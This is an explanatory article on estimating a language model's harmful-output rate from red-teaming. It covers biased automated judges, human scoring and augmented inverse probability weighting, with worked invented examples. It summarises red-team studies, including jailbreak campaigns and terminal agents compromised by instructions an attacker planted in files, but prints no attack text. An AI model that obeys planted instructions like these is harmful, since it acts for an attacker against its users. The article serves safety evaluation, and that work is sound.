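# Estimating a model's harmful-output rate from adaptive red-teaming with an automated judge, human scores and augmented inverse probability weighting

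## What is a harmful-output rate, and why do simple averages get it wrong?

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find out how it fails. An attack on a language model is usually a prompt that requests something the model should refuse, often worded to get past the refusal. The model responds, and a person or an automated judge decides whether the response is harmful. The harmful-output rate is the share of responses that human scorers would call harmful, over a stated list or distribution of prompts.

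Developers and outside evaluators use harmful-output rates to argue that one model is safer than another, or that a new safeguard worked. A red-team exercise can produce tens of thousands of responses, but people have time to read only a few hundred. Most studies therefore rely on a judge, an automated classifier or second language model that scores every response but makes mistakes. Augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW) is a statistical method that averages the judge's predictions over all responses and uses the human scores to correct that average. The case for using it depends on how inaccurate the simpler averages can be.

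### What the rate refers to

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain that a rate is meaningful only if the study specifies a success criterion, a distribution of harmful requests, and conditions such as how much access the attacker has. The success criterion determines whether a response counts as harmful, and the judge only approximates it. The rate is the probability that the tested model's response to a request drawn from the distribution meets the criterion under those conditions.

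If human scorers decide what counts as harmful, each response has a score Y, which is 1 if a person would judge it harmful and 0 if they would judge it harmless. The rate is based on Y for all responses, although people score only a minority of them. Y depends on the rule the scorers follow. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) let scorers count malicious code as harmful even if it would not run, provided the response showed intent to comply. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used a similar rule for weapons and hacking but required a plausible harmful consequence for fake news. People also disagree when they follow the same rule. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), two authors separately marked 1,200 responses as refusals or not. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance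 agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Human scoring is scarce because it is slow. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping agents on StakeBench, where one run can last 100 steps and a reviewer has to follow the whole record. Model access for the whole study, including automated judging, cost about $850. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 39 used classifiers, 35 used language-model judges and 13 used human annotation, often in combination.

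Any rate estimated from a sample carries chance error, which a confidence interval expresses. If a study were repeated many times, 95% of its 95% intervals should contain the true value. The share that actually do is the interval's coverage. Wan and colleagues found that 4.2% of 520 responses from one model were harmful by human score, and a standard 95% interval around that figure runs from about 2.8% to 6.3%. That width reflects only chance error in sampling. If the scores are consistently too high or too low, or the sample over-represents one sort of response, the interval is in the wrong place and more data only makes it narrower.

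### Three kinds of adaptive choice

Adaptive selection means using earlier results to choose what to do next. It happens at three points in red-teaming, and these affect the rate in very different ways.

An evaluator may choose adaptively which prompt to draw from a fixed pool. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, describes a bank of adversarial prompts of known difficulty, where software picks each prompt based on how the model has done so far. The evaluator is still estimating the harmful-output rate for the whole pool. If the software draws at random with known probabilities, an analyst can use those probabilities to weight the results and correct for the uneven selection. A rule that always takes the single most informative prompt gives the others zero probability on that draw, so the analyst has no usable weights.

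After the judge has scored every response, an evaluator may also choose adaptively which ones to send to a person. Suppose the first fifty human scores reveal several harmful responses in Hindi that the judge had passed. The evaluator might then send people more Hindi responses. A response's scoring probability is the chance that it goes to a human, fixed before the draw. Later results may change that probability for responses that are still waiting.

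The attacker makes the third choice by writing a new prompt after reading a refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes automated attackers that probe the model and adjust their strategy over several turns. Uneven sampling from a pool and uneven human scoring change how often each item on a known list appears, whereas an attacker's rewriting adds prompts that were not on the list. In general, nobody can state the probability that a given new prompt would appear.

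### Three averages that miss

An invented example shows the first two failures. A model answers 10,000 prompts drawn at random from a pool. The judge flags 1,000 responses as harmful, and people then score 300 responses, most of them flagged.

| Judge's verdict | Responses | Harmful by human standard | Sent to people | Harmful among those, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 60 |
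| Harmless | 9,000 | 90 | 100 | 1 |

The true harmful-output rate among these responses is 390 in 10,000, or 3.9%.

**The judge's own rate** is 10%. The chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab gives the general formula. If α is the true rate, the judge reports on average

true-positive rate × α + false-positive rate × (1 − α),

where the true-positive rate is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags. In the example those are about 77% and 7%. Seven per cent sounds tolerable, but it applies to 9,610 harmless responses and produces 700 false alarms, against 300 correct flags. The usual 95% interval would run from 9.4% to 10.6%. With ten times as many responses it would run from 9.8% to 10.2%, still nowhere near 3.9%.

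A judge can also report too little harm. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents that work in a computer terminal and read files containing instructions planted by an attacker. In a sample that people also scored, the judge marked 23.7% of runs as compromised and the people marked 27.9%. The judge caught 60% of the compromised runs and, by the formula, must have flagged about 10% of the others. A judge with exactly those error rates would report too little harm when the true rate was above roughly 20% and too much when it was below. At a true rate of 2%, it would report nearly 11%. Because the size and direction of the bias depend on the true rate, a bias measured in one setting can't simply be subtracted in every other.

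Wan and colleagues show that the estimated rate depends heavily on the choice of judge. They ran eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 responses from two models. Human scores gave rates of 4.2% and 5.0%, a difference well within chance, while the evaluators' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One classifier made the first model look more than twice as vulnerable as the second, and another reversed the ranking, also by more than a factor of two. The human labels came from a single annotator, so they are a reference point rather than a definitive answer, but at least one of those two classifiers must have ranked the models incorrectly.

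The raw rate among human-scored responses is 61 in 300, or about 20%. Even if every score is correct, this average is five times the true rate, because people mainly scored responses that the judge had already flagged. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports a 240-item human audit that deliberately over-samples disagreements between judges, and explicitly cautions that the audit's label proportions "are not ASR estimates" (ASR stands for attack success rate).

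Weighting by the known scoring probabilities corrects this. A flagged response had a 200 in 1,000 chance of being scored by a person, so each one scored stands for 5. An unflagged response had a 100 in 9,000 chance, so each one scored stands for 90. The weighted count is 60 × 5 + 1 × 90 = 390, which gives 3.9% again. This estimate is right on average but can be well off in any one study. More than a third of the time, the 100 scored unflagged responses would include no harmful ones, and the estimate would drop to about 3.0%. With two harmful ones, it would rise to about 4.8%. AIPW applies the same weights to the difference between the human score and the prediction, which makes the estimate vary less when the predictions are good.

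**The campaign's attack success rate** is the share of attempts in a red-team campaign that were counted as successful. Even with perfect scoring, it would be a poor estimate of the model's harmful-output rate because it describes only the prompts the campaign happened to use. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of adversarial prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Two earlier models did worse than the new one, which OpenAI says is expected, adding that their results on such prompts do not represent performance on real traffic. Prompts tuned to one model can be less effective even on a closely related model. Chang and colleagues trained small models repeatedly, changing only the random seed. When the seed of the main training run differed, the best of 91 attack templates for one model was also the best for its counterpart in only 27% of pairs.

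Selection within a benchmark has the same effect. Nguyen and colleagues report an average success rate of 19.6% across their whole benchmark, as scored by the judge. The rate without defences was 58.2% on a subset of attacks and tasks that they picked because agents were most vulnerable there. They reasonably used the subset to compare defences, and they warn against extrapolating the absolute reductions to the full benchmark.

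The number of attempts also matters. Stanford AIMS Lab calculates that if a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response on each try, 392 tries will produce at least one about 98% of the time. If a campaign counts a prompt as a success when any try works, its success rate is the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful response, not the share of responses that are harmful. The first figure may well be the right one for a persistent attacker, but the two are not comparable.

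### What studies do with their human scores

Some studies have people check only the responses the judge flags, since most of the others are harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did so because labelling the rest was "prohibitively inefficient given realistic annotation budgets". *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) largely follows that approach and uses the result to calculate a corrected success rate. If a fraction p of the checked responses are truly harmful, and a harmful request produced K flagged responses, the request contributes 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, the chance that at least one of those responses is truly harmful. The corrected rate is the average of these contributions over all requests.

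This removes false alarms, assuming that flags on the same request are right or wrong independently. If the judge repeatedly misreads one kind of answer, five flags on a request may all reflect the same mistake, and the formula will greatly overestimate the attack's success. It also doesn't correct for harmful responses that the judge labels harmless, because a request with no flags contributes zero whatever the model wrote. In the invented example, correcting flags alone would give 3.0% and leave out the other 90 harmful responses. Weighting cannot recover them because their probability of being scored was zero.

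Wang and colleagues had enough human reviews to make a much better estimate. They randomly selected half of their 3,168 attacked runs (1,584) and had people review them without knowing which agent had produced each one. The judge and the human consensus agreed on attack success in 90.66% of cases. The paper reports this agreement as validation of the judge and keeps the judge's rates as its results.

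Percent agreement is a weak guide to the error in a rate. Here it implies about 148 disagreements. The judge's overall rate on those runs is exactly right if the disagreements split evenly between false alarms and missed harms, but off by more than nine points if they are all of one kind. That difference matters because two of the four agent and model combinations were less than one point apart on indirect attacks, at 52.99% and 53.85%. Agreement is even more misleading when harm is rare. At a true rate of 2%, a judge that called everything harmless would agree with people 98% of the time. The plain success rate from human scores in the random half would have been an unbiased estimate for all 3,168 runs, at least by the reviewers' standard.

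Nguyen and colleagues had far fewer human scores, covering 219 of 41,824 runs. They chose 119 of these runs by proportional random sampling and another 100 from runs on which a committee of three judges had disagreed. Such disagreements made up 9.1% of the runs that the committee scored, but at least 46% of the human sample. Oversampling them is a reasonable way to learn about judge errors, which are more common where judges disagree. But because of it, neither the 23.7% nor the 27.9% describes the benchmark. The paper cautions that population-level estimates need weighting, and the team recorded the inclusion probabilities required for it. The headline average of 19.6% is still based on the judge's scores, without a human correction.

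In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) use a judge that scores each response between 0 and 1, and they count 0.5 or more as a successful attack. One annotator labelled 250 responses from four experimental conditions, sampled by band of judge score, with extra responses from the two bands next to the cut-off, where a small change in score can change the verdict. Agreement between the annotator and the judge was 80%. The paper then describes using stratum weights to apply each band's disagreement to the full conditions, and reports shifts in the success rate of +7.2, +1.6, −3.4 and +3.4 percentage points.

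This is the right kind of calculation, but the weights may have had no effect. All four shifts match, after rounding, the unweighted differences between human and judge rates in the sample, and effective weights should have changed at least some of them. In the first condition, for instance, people called 59.4% of responses successful and the judge 52.2%. Each shift also rests on a net difference of one to five responses and is reported without an uncertainty interval, so the finding that human labels would not reverse the main orderings is less secure than it looks.

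AI companies' reports describe their prompts more clearly than the error in their scoring. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic ran a set of harmful prompts covering 16 policy areas in seven languages and reported that 94.67% of responses, plus or minus 0.73 points, did not facilitate the requested harm, which gives a harmful-output rate of 5.33% by the company's grading. With the system prompt of its consumer product, the harmless share was 99.53%. The company describes its grading as "deliberately conservative" because it flagged many responses that actively discouraged drug use but also contained procedural detail. Policy experts also read transcripts, but to describe the model's behaviour in words. Strict grading is useful for finding problems, but it means that the 5.33% rate may be higher than human scorers would give, and the 0.73-point margin cannot be used to estimate how much higher.

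## How does AIPW combine the judge's predictions with human scores?

A second invented example, in which harm is rarer, shows how AIPW works. A model gives 10,000 responses to prompts drawn at random from a pool, and 100 are harmful by the human standard, a rate of 1%. The judge flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones.

| Judge's verdict | Responses | Harmful | Harmless |
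|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 288 | 90 | 198 |
| Unflagged | 9,712 | 10 | 9,702 |

The evaluator knows only that the judge flagged 288 responses and left 9,712 unflagged. The evaluator then sends each flagged response to a person with probability 1/2 and each unflagged one with probability 1/40, using a random number generator to decide each case separately. This takes about 387 human scores on average.

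### Building the estimator

Every response gets a prediction m, which is the human score the evaluator expects it to receive given the judge's output. Statisticians call the rule that produces m an outcome model. The simplest rule uses the verdict as m, 1 for flagged and 0 for unflagged, so the average of m is the judge's rate, 2.88%. A better rule sets m to the estimated probability that a response with that verdict is harmful. Suppose an earlier batch of human scores suggested that about 30% of flagged responses and 0.1% of unflagged ones are harmful. With m set to 0.3 and 0.001, the average prediction is (288 × 0.3 + 9,712 × 0.001) / 10,000, or 0.96%. This is close to the truth only because the earlier batch resembled this one, and the evaluator couldn't detect a mismatch from the average alone.

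The human scores give a separate estimate, using the same weighting as in the first example. Let R be 1 if a person scored the response and 0 if not, and let π be the probability that the response is scored. The inverse-probability-weighted average is the mean of RY/π over all responses, with unscored responses counting as zero. It goes back to *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952). Suppose people score a random draw of 146 flagged responses, of which 46 are harmful, and 240 unflagged ones, of which 1 is harmful. Each flagged response has a weight of 2 and each unflagged one a weight of 40, so the estimate is (46 × 2 + 1 × 40) / 10,000, or 1.32%.

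AIPW puts the two together by averaging

m + (R/π)(Y − m)

over all responses. An unscored response contributes its prediction and nothing else. A scored response also contributes the gap between the human score and the prediction, multiplied by the same weight, 1/π. In the example:

- The predictions add up to 96.1 harmful responses.
- The flagged responses add a correction of 2 × (46 − 146 × 0.3) = 4.4.
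- The unflagged responses add 40 × (1 − 240 × 0.001) = 30.4.

The total is 130.9 in 10,000, or 1.31%. With the raw verdict as m, the sum is 288 − 2 × 100 + 40 × 1 = 128, or 1.28%. The estimates from the two sets of predictions alone differ by almost two percentage points, but after correction with the same human scores they differ by only about 0.03 points.

Both estimates are above 1% because the draw happened to include one of the ten missed harms. If all 240 unflagged responses had been harmless, the estimate with calibrated predictions would have been 0.91%. About 78% of draws would contain no missed harm.

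### Where the formula comes from

Survey statisticians and biostatisticians arrived at this formula separately. A survey statistician often knows something about everyone in the population, such as age or last year's income, but measures the outcome only for a sample. The difference estimator adds up predictions for the whole population and corrects the total with the weighted prediction errors from the sample. Cassel, Särndal and Wretman (1976) developed it for finite populations in *Some results on generalized difference estimation and generalized regression estimation*. Rosén (2000), in *Generalized Regression Estimation and Pareto πps*, says the same paper contains the "embryo" of the generalized regression estimator, which gets its predictions from a regression fitted to the sample. Breidt and Opsomer (2017), in *Model-Assisted Survey Estimation with Modern Prediction Techniques*, review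 versions that use machine learning for the predictions.

The name AIPW comes from research on missing data. Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao (1994), in *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed*, studied data missing "either by design or happenstance", where the analyst knows or can model the probability that a value is observed. Medical studies often face the harder case, in which patients drop out for reasons nobody recorded. An evaluator who uses a random number generator to choose which responses humans score knows these probabilities, as a survey statistician does.

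Researchers were slow to connect the two literatures. Tsiatis and Davidian (2011) welcomed a review of the connection as "long overdue", and Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, makes a similar complaint about recent machine-learning work. The connection is useful because results on sampling design and variance from decades of survey research apply directly to evaluations that combine a judge with human scores.

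### Why the estimate is right on average

Let X be everything recorded about a response before the draw: the prompt, the text and the judge's output. The evaluator computes both m and π from X. For a response with a given X and Y, R equals 1 with probability π, so R/π is 1 on average. Therefore

E[m + (R/π)(Y − m) | X, Y] = m + (Y − m) = Y.

The judge's prediction m cancels out of the estimator's expected value, leaving the average human score over all responses, which is the harmful-output rate. The proof doesn't require m to be accurate, so even a judge that flagged responses by coin toss would give an unbiased, though noisy, estimate.

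The proof depends on how the evaluator collected the human scores. Every response needs a positive probability π of being scored, and the evaluator has to fix and log π before the draw, then draw responses according to it. If a researcher browses the transcripts and picks out the interesting ones, there is no such log, and plausible probabilities written down afterwards can't replace it.

Selection must also be independent of Y, given what the evaluator logged. A random number generator guarantees this when responses are drawn, but reviewers can break the independence later by skipping some of them. Suppose they score every harmless response they receive but skip one in five of the harmful ones because the content is distressing. In the example, the estimate would then average about 0.85% instead of 1%. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) tested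 the case where the chance of seeing an outcome depends on the outcome itself, and found that every method they tried was biased, including the plain average of the labels. An evaluator should therefore record skipped reviews and follow up on them, rather than treat them as never selected.

AIPW also requires that a person give a response the same score whether or not the sampling rule picked it, and whatever else is in the batch. Reviewers who can see the judge's verdict may defer to it, and those who have just read many alarming transcripts may see harm in the next one. When harm is rare, even a few scoring errors matter. If reviewers wrongly marked one in 200 of the harmless unflagged responses as harmful, the estimate in the example would rise by 0.49 percentage points, from 1% to about 1.5%. AIPW can't detect such errors because it treats the human score as correct.

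### Training the predictions on the same human scores

The cancellation also needs m to be independent of the human scores that correct it. An evaluator who has collected 386 human scores will naturally want to train a classifier on them, so that m reflects how this judge errs on this model. Using the same scores to correct the classifier then breaks this independence.

In the extreme case, the classifier memorises its training data, so Y − m is zero for every scored response and the correction disappears. The estimate is then the classifier's average over all responses, including its errors on the ones nobody scored. The estimated uncertainty also shrinks, because the errors on the scored responses look tiny. Song and colleagues call this "double-dipping". In their experiments predicting housing prices from satellite images, it produced intervals that were too narrow and contained the true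 value less often than they should.

Cross-fitting avoids the problem without wasting scores:

1. Split all the responses, scored and unscored, at random into (say) five groups.
2. For each group, train the classifier on the human scores from the other four groups and use it to predict m for this one.
3. Compute m + (R/π)(Y − m) for every response with those predictions, and average the results.

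Each human score then corrects a classifier that was trained without it, but every score still contributes to training. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses this idea to estimate a mean and compares it with the simpler method of training on one part of the labels and correcting with the rest. The single split is also unbiased, but it leaves the training labels out of the estimation step.

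*Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (2026) proves that cross-fitting makes the estimate exactly unbiased, even in small samples. The confidence interval also requires the fitted classifiers to approach a fixed rule as the data grow. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that without cross-fitting, an analyst has to limit the classifier's flexibility. Using the same data to fit m and compute the estimate does little damage in large samples when m is two numbers, one for flagged and one for unflagged responses, but it is much riskier when m is a language model fine-tuned on a few hundred transcripts.

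### Variance and the confidence interval

To see how much the estimate varies, rewrite each response's contribution as

Y + (R/π − 1)(Y − m).

For a given response, only R is random, and R/π has variance π(1 − π)/π², which equals 1/π − 1. The contribution therefore varies around Y with variance (Y − m)²(1/π − 1). Y also varies from one response to the next. Adding these two sources and dividing by the number of responses n gives

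Var = (1/n)(Var(Y) + E[(Y − m)²(1/π − 1)]),

the formula in Zrnic and Candès (2024), *Active Statistical Inference*. Var(Y)/n is the uncertainty that would remain if people scored everything. The other part is the price of leaving responses unscored, and it is large where a response has both a big prediction error and a small scoring probability.

The formula treats responses as independent. If a campaign tries each prompt twenty times, the twenty responses to a prompt will tend to be similar, so the analyst should use one average per prompt.

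The formula includes Var(Y)/n if the rate refers to the pool from which the prompts came. If the rate refers only to these 10,000 responses, the term drops out, because their human scores are fixed and only the selection is random. In the example, dropping it lowers the standard error from 0.23 to 0.21 percentage points. Mozer urges researchers to choose deliberately which rate they want to estimate.

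The squared error (Y − m)² is smallest on average when m equals μ, the true expected human score given X, which is the share of harmful responses among all those with the same record. The best prediction is therefore a calibrated probability rather than a verdict. In the example, the standard error for the pool's rate is 0.23 points with the calibrated m, 0.24 with no prediction (m = 0 everywhere), and 0.26 with the raw verdict. The raw verdict is worse than leaving the judge out of m because 198 of the 288 flags are wrong and each one needs correcting. The calibrated m gains little over m = 0 because most of the variance comes from the ten missed harms, for which m is close to zero either way.

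The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. To get the standard error, the analyst computes the contribution m + (R/π)(Y − m) for each response, takes the standard deviation of all n contributions and divides it by √n. Zrnic and Candès prove that the interval's coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows.

For the draw described earlier, the standard error is 0.42 points and the interval is 0.49% to 2.13%. A single missed harm with a weight of 40 accounts for about nine-tenths of the estimated variance. If the same draw had contained no missed harm, the standard error would have been 0.12 points and the interval 0.67% to 1.15%. The true standard error is 0.23 points, so with 386 human scores the reported standard error can be off by a factor of about two in either direction.

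### When the scoring probabilities are a guess

Textbooks often describe AIPW as "doubly robust". Bang and Robins (2005), in *Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models*, call an estimator doubly robust if it converges to the truth when at least one of two models is correct, the model for the missing data or the model for the outcome. They credit Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins with establishing the property in 1999, five years after the estimator appeared.

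The reason is visible in the bias. Suppose the analyst has lost the log and replaces π with a guess π̂. On average R/π̂ is π/π̂ instead of 1, and the expected error of the estimate becomes

E[(π/π̂ − 1)(μ − m)].

The bias is zero if the guessed probabilities are right everywhere or if the predictions equal μ everywhere. Otherwise the error in the probabilities multiplies the error in the predictions, so two small errors produce a much smaller bias.

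Suppose the analyst in the example believes that each flagged response had a 40% probability of being scored by a person, when the true probability was 50%. With the raw verdict as m, the estimate averages 0.50%, half the true rate. With the calibrated m of 0.3, which is close to the true share of 31.25%, the bias is 0.01 percentage points. The analyst could have found the right probability by counting how many flagged responses people scored, since it depended only on the verdict. Counting would not have helped if the probability had also depended on a reviewer's hunches.

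A doubly robust estimator protects against bias when either the outcome model or the missingness model is wrong, but not when both are. Bang and Robins simulated 1,000 studies of 500 people each, with a true mean of 1. The estimator's average bias was −0.02 when only the outcome model was wrong and 0.00 when only the missingness model was wrong. With both wrong it was −0.32, about the same as for plain inverse weighting with the wrong probabilities (−0.31).

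They also acknowledge that a badly wrong outcome model can make AIPW less precise than inverse weighting when the probabilities are right, although they expect this to be rare in practice. In their simulation of a treatment effect, AIPW had a variance of 0.28 and inverse weighting had 0.21. The problem may be less rare in red-teaming. In the example, using the judge's raw verdicts as predictions gave a less precise estimate than using no predictions, even though the judge was right on 98% of harmless responses.

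If the evaluator kept the log of sampling probabilities, the AIPW estimate is unbiased whatever m is, so double robustness is not a further reason to use AIPW. Double robustness matters when the human scores were collected without a sampling design. The estimate's accuracy then depends on m being close to μ, but evaluators usually collect human scores because they doubt that it is.

### Prediction-powered inference

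Many papers on automated judges use the name prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). They estimate a mean by taking the average prediction over a large unlabelled set and adding a correction, which they call a rectifier. The rectifier is the average of Y − m over a small labelled set.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates a mean using AIPW with the same scoring probability for every response. If people score h of the n responses, chosen uniformly at random, then π = h/n, and the weighted correction (1/n) Σ (R/π)(Y − m) becomes (1/h) Σ R(Y − m), the average error among the scored responses. Zrnic and Candès point out this equivalence. Mozer argues that the PPI literature has not fully acknowledged that the estimator is the survey statisticians' difference estimator. That is a little unfair to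 the original paper, in which Angelopoulos and colleagues state that their mean estimator "is the difference estimator" and mention AIPW as a related method. They added estimators for many other quantities, such as quantiles and regression coefficients, and versions of the interval that don't rely on a large-sample approximation.

Basic PPI can be less precise than ignoring the judge. Suppose the evaluator in the example picks 400 responses uniformly at random. For the rate among the 10,000 responses, the plain average of the human scores has a standard error of 0.49 percentage points, while PPI with the raw verdict has a standard error of 0.70. Song and colleagues give the general formula, which simplifies to a rule of thumb for yes-or-no verdicts when people score only a small fraction of the responses. The raw verdict helps only if the harmful share among flagged responses exceeds the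 share among unflagged ones by more than about 50 percentage points. Here the gap is 31 points. When harm is rare, the gap can be too small even if the judge is very accurate overall.

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a tuning weight λ that multiplies the predictions. The estimate becomes

average of Y among scored responses + λ × (average prediction overall − average prediction among scored responses).

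Setting λ to 1 gives basic PPI, and 0 gives the plain human average. In AIPW notation, λ replaces m with λm. Any λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, and the analyst tries to choose the one that minimises the variance. For a yes-or-no verdict averaged over all responses, the best λ is the difference between the two harmful shares, 0.31 in the example. This lowers the standard error to 0.42 points, below both 0.70 and 0.49. In practice the analyst has to estimate λ from the human scores, so the guarantee of doing no worse than the human average holds only approximately in small samples.

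Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with yes-or-no verdicts, a well-tuned λ is as precise in large samples as the calibrated probability μ, and that no standard estimator using the verdict alone can do better. With graded judge scores, a flexible calibration curve can be more precise than a single multiplier. In their simulations with 2,000 items and judges that were 60% to 80% accurate, tuning typically made intervals 35% to 55% narrower than those from basic PPI. The lowest true rate they simulated was 10%, well above the rates found in most safety evaluations.

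They also tested the methods on human preferences between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models, revealing the human labels for a random tenth of the 414 to 494 comparisons per pair. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals for the win rate were on average 0.35 to 0.44 wide with basic PPI and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with tuned PPI. But by the standard formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The experiment is good evidence for tuning, but it doesn't show that these rather weak judges were worth using.

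### Planning the number of human reviews

Researchers can also use the variance formula to calculate, before a study begins, how many human scores it needs. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) criticises studies that use human ratings only to validate a judge. Kim proposes keeping the human ratings as the target, treating the judge's ratings as supporting data, and combining the two using the doubly robust estimator.

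The plan begins with n\*, the number of human ratings that would give the desired precision if there were no judge. Let N be the number of responses the judge scores, and let R² be the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's output can predict. With a uniform scoring probability π, the combined study matches the precision of n\* human ratings when

1/n\* = (1/N)[1 + (1/π − 1)(1 − R²)].

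The evaluator solves this for π, and the number of reviews is πN. In Kim's example, n\* is 200 and R² is 0.70. If the judge scores 2,000 responses, people need to score only 65 of them. If people can score 100 responses, 400 judged responses are enough.

Running the judge on more responses has diminishing returns, because the number of reviews never falls below n\*(1 − R²), which is 60 in this case. With a weak judge, it saves very few reviews. For n\* = 100, doubling the judged responses from 200 to 400 reduces the reviews from 95 to 92 if R² = 0.1, and from 33 to 25 if R² = 0.8. Kim extends the formula to groups of responses with different scoring probabilities, where the saving over uniform sampling reached 12.9%, but that calculation assumes the variance in human scores is the same in every group. In the running example, the variance is about 200 times larger among flagged responses than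 among unflagged ones.

R² is hard to guess from a judge's accuracy. The judge in the running example catches 90% of harmful responses and clears 98% of harmless ones, but its R² is only 0.27. With this judge's help, about 370 reviews would match 500 human-only reviews, a useful saving but much smaller than the one in Kim's example. The saving also requires calibrated predictions. Kim writes that a judge reduces the number of reviews even when R² is modest, but also describes using the judge's rating in place of the expected human rating, which can increase the number of reviews when harm is rare. With raw verdicts as m, the evaluator in the example would need about 1,000 reviews to match 500 human-only reviews.

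Kim warns that a pilot study may overestimate R², which would leave the main study with too few reviews. If the true R² in the 65-review plan were 0.5 instead of 0.70, the study would be as precise as about 126 human ratings instead of the planned 200. The suggested safeguard is to plan with a deliberately low R² or try a range of values. A range is more realistic for rare harms, because a pilot of 100 uniformly sampled responses at a 1% harm rate contains one harmful response on average, and more than a third of such pilots contain none.

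## How should responses be chosen for human scoring, and how much work does the judge save?

Kim's formula gives the number of human scores a study needs once the evaluator has decided how to sample. The sampling rule can matter more than the number of scores. In the running example, 500 human scores can give a standard error from 0.21 to 0.64 percentage points, depending on which responses people read and which predictions go into the estimate.

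### The best scoring probabilities

The scoring probabilities π affect the variance of AIPW only through the average of (Y − m)²/π. Let e² be the expected squared error of a response's prediction, E[(Y − m)² | X], so e is the typical size of the error. An evaluator who can collect h human scores wants to choose probabilities that add up to h and minimize the sum of e²/π over all responses.

Raising one response's probability by a small amount δ lowers that sum by about δe²/π². If the reduction were larger for response A than for response B, the evaluator could move some probability from B to A and get a more precise estimate for the same number of human scores. At the best allocation no such move helps, so e/π is the same for every response, which means π should be proportional to e. Zrnic and Candès derive this rule for AIPW and note that the same optimisation problem appears in survey sampling.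 Where the rule gives a probability above 1, the evaluator sets it to 1 and shares the remaining budget among the other responses in proportion to e.

For a yes-or-no score with a calibrated prediction p, e is √(p(1 − p)). In the running example, 31.25% of flagged responses are harmful, so e is 0.46. About 0.1% of unflagged responses are harmful, so e is 0.032. A flagged response should therefore be about 14 times as likely to be scored as an unflagged one, even though it is about 300 times as likely to be harmful. The values of e sum to about 445 over all 10,000 responses, so with 500 human scores the evaluator multiplies each value by 500/445. The scoring probabilities are then 0.52 for flagged responses and 0.036 for unflagged ones, which means humans score about 150 flagged and 350 unflagged responses.

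The square root makes a big difference when harm is rare. For yes-or-no scores, Zrnic and Candès suggest measuring the judge's uncertainty by 2 × min(p, 1 − p) and making π proportional to it. In the example, this measure is 300 times larger for flagged than for unflagged responses. An evaluator using it would send all 288 flagged responses to people and have only 212 scores left for the other 9,712.

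### What 500 human scores buy

The table compares five designs. S, the sum of (Y − m)²(1/π − 1) over all 10,000 responses, measures the uncertainty from leaving some unscored. The last column gives the number of plain, uniformly sampled human scores needed for the same precision.

| Design | Predictions | Flagged / unflagged scored | S | Standard error (points) | Worth in plain human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
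| Uniform | None (m = 0) | 14 / 486 | 1,900 | 0.45 | 495 |
| Uniform | Raw verdicts | 14 / 486 | 3,952 | 0.64 | 244 |
| Uniform | Calibrated | 14 / 486 | 1,365 | 0.38 | 676 |
| All flagged, some unflagged | Calibrated | 288 / 212 | 448 | 0.23 | 1,811 |
| π proportional to e | Calibrated | 150 / 350 | 324 | 0.21 | 2,340 |

Under uniform sampling π is 1/20, so 1/π − 1 is 19. S is then 19 times the total squared error of the predictions:

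- With no predictions, each of the 100 harmful responses has a squared error of 1, and S is 100 × 19 = 1,900.
- The raw verdicts are wrong on 208 responses, so S is 208 × 19 = 3,952.
- With calibrated predictions the total squared error is 61.9 among flagged responses and 10.0 among unflagged ones, and S is 71.9 × 19, or about 1,365.

If people score every flagged response, those responses add nothing to S. The unflagged ones have π = 212/9,712, so 1/π − 1 is 44.8 and S is about 448. With π proportional to e, the flagged responses add 57 and the unflagged ones 267, so S is about 324.

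The variation in harm between responses adds 99 (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) in every design. The standard error in percentage points is √(99 + S)/100. For the uniform design with raw verdicts, the standard error is √4,051/100, or 0.64.

Uniform sampling does badly because people score only about 14 flagged responses, although flagged responses account for 86% of the calibrated predictions' squared error. The judge's verdicts are useful mainly for choosing which responses people score. If the evaluator used the verdicts only to set the sampling probabilities in the last design, with m = 0 in the estimator, the standard error would still be 0.21.

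Having people read everything the judge flags isn't the best policy here, because moving 138 readings from flagged to unflagged responses adds 57 to the flagged group's contribution to S and removes about 180 from the unflagged group's. Reading every flagged response would be close to ideal if only one unflagged response in 10,000 were harmful, instead of one in 1,000. The earlier design, with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/40, gives the same standard error of 0.23 with 387 human scores.

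### Drawing fixed numbers from each group

An evaluator can also divide the responses into groups, called strata, and draw a fixed number at random from each. The best number for each group is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its prediction errors, a rule called Neyman allocation in survey statistics. In the example, this rule gives the same 150 flagged and 350 unflagged responses.

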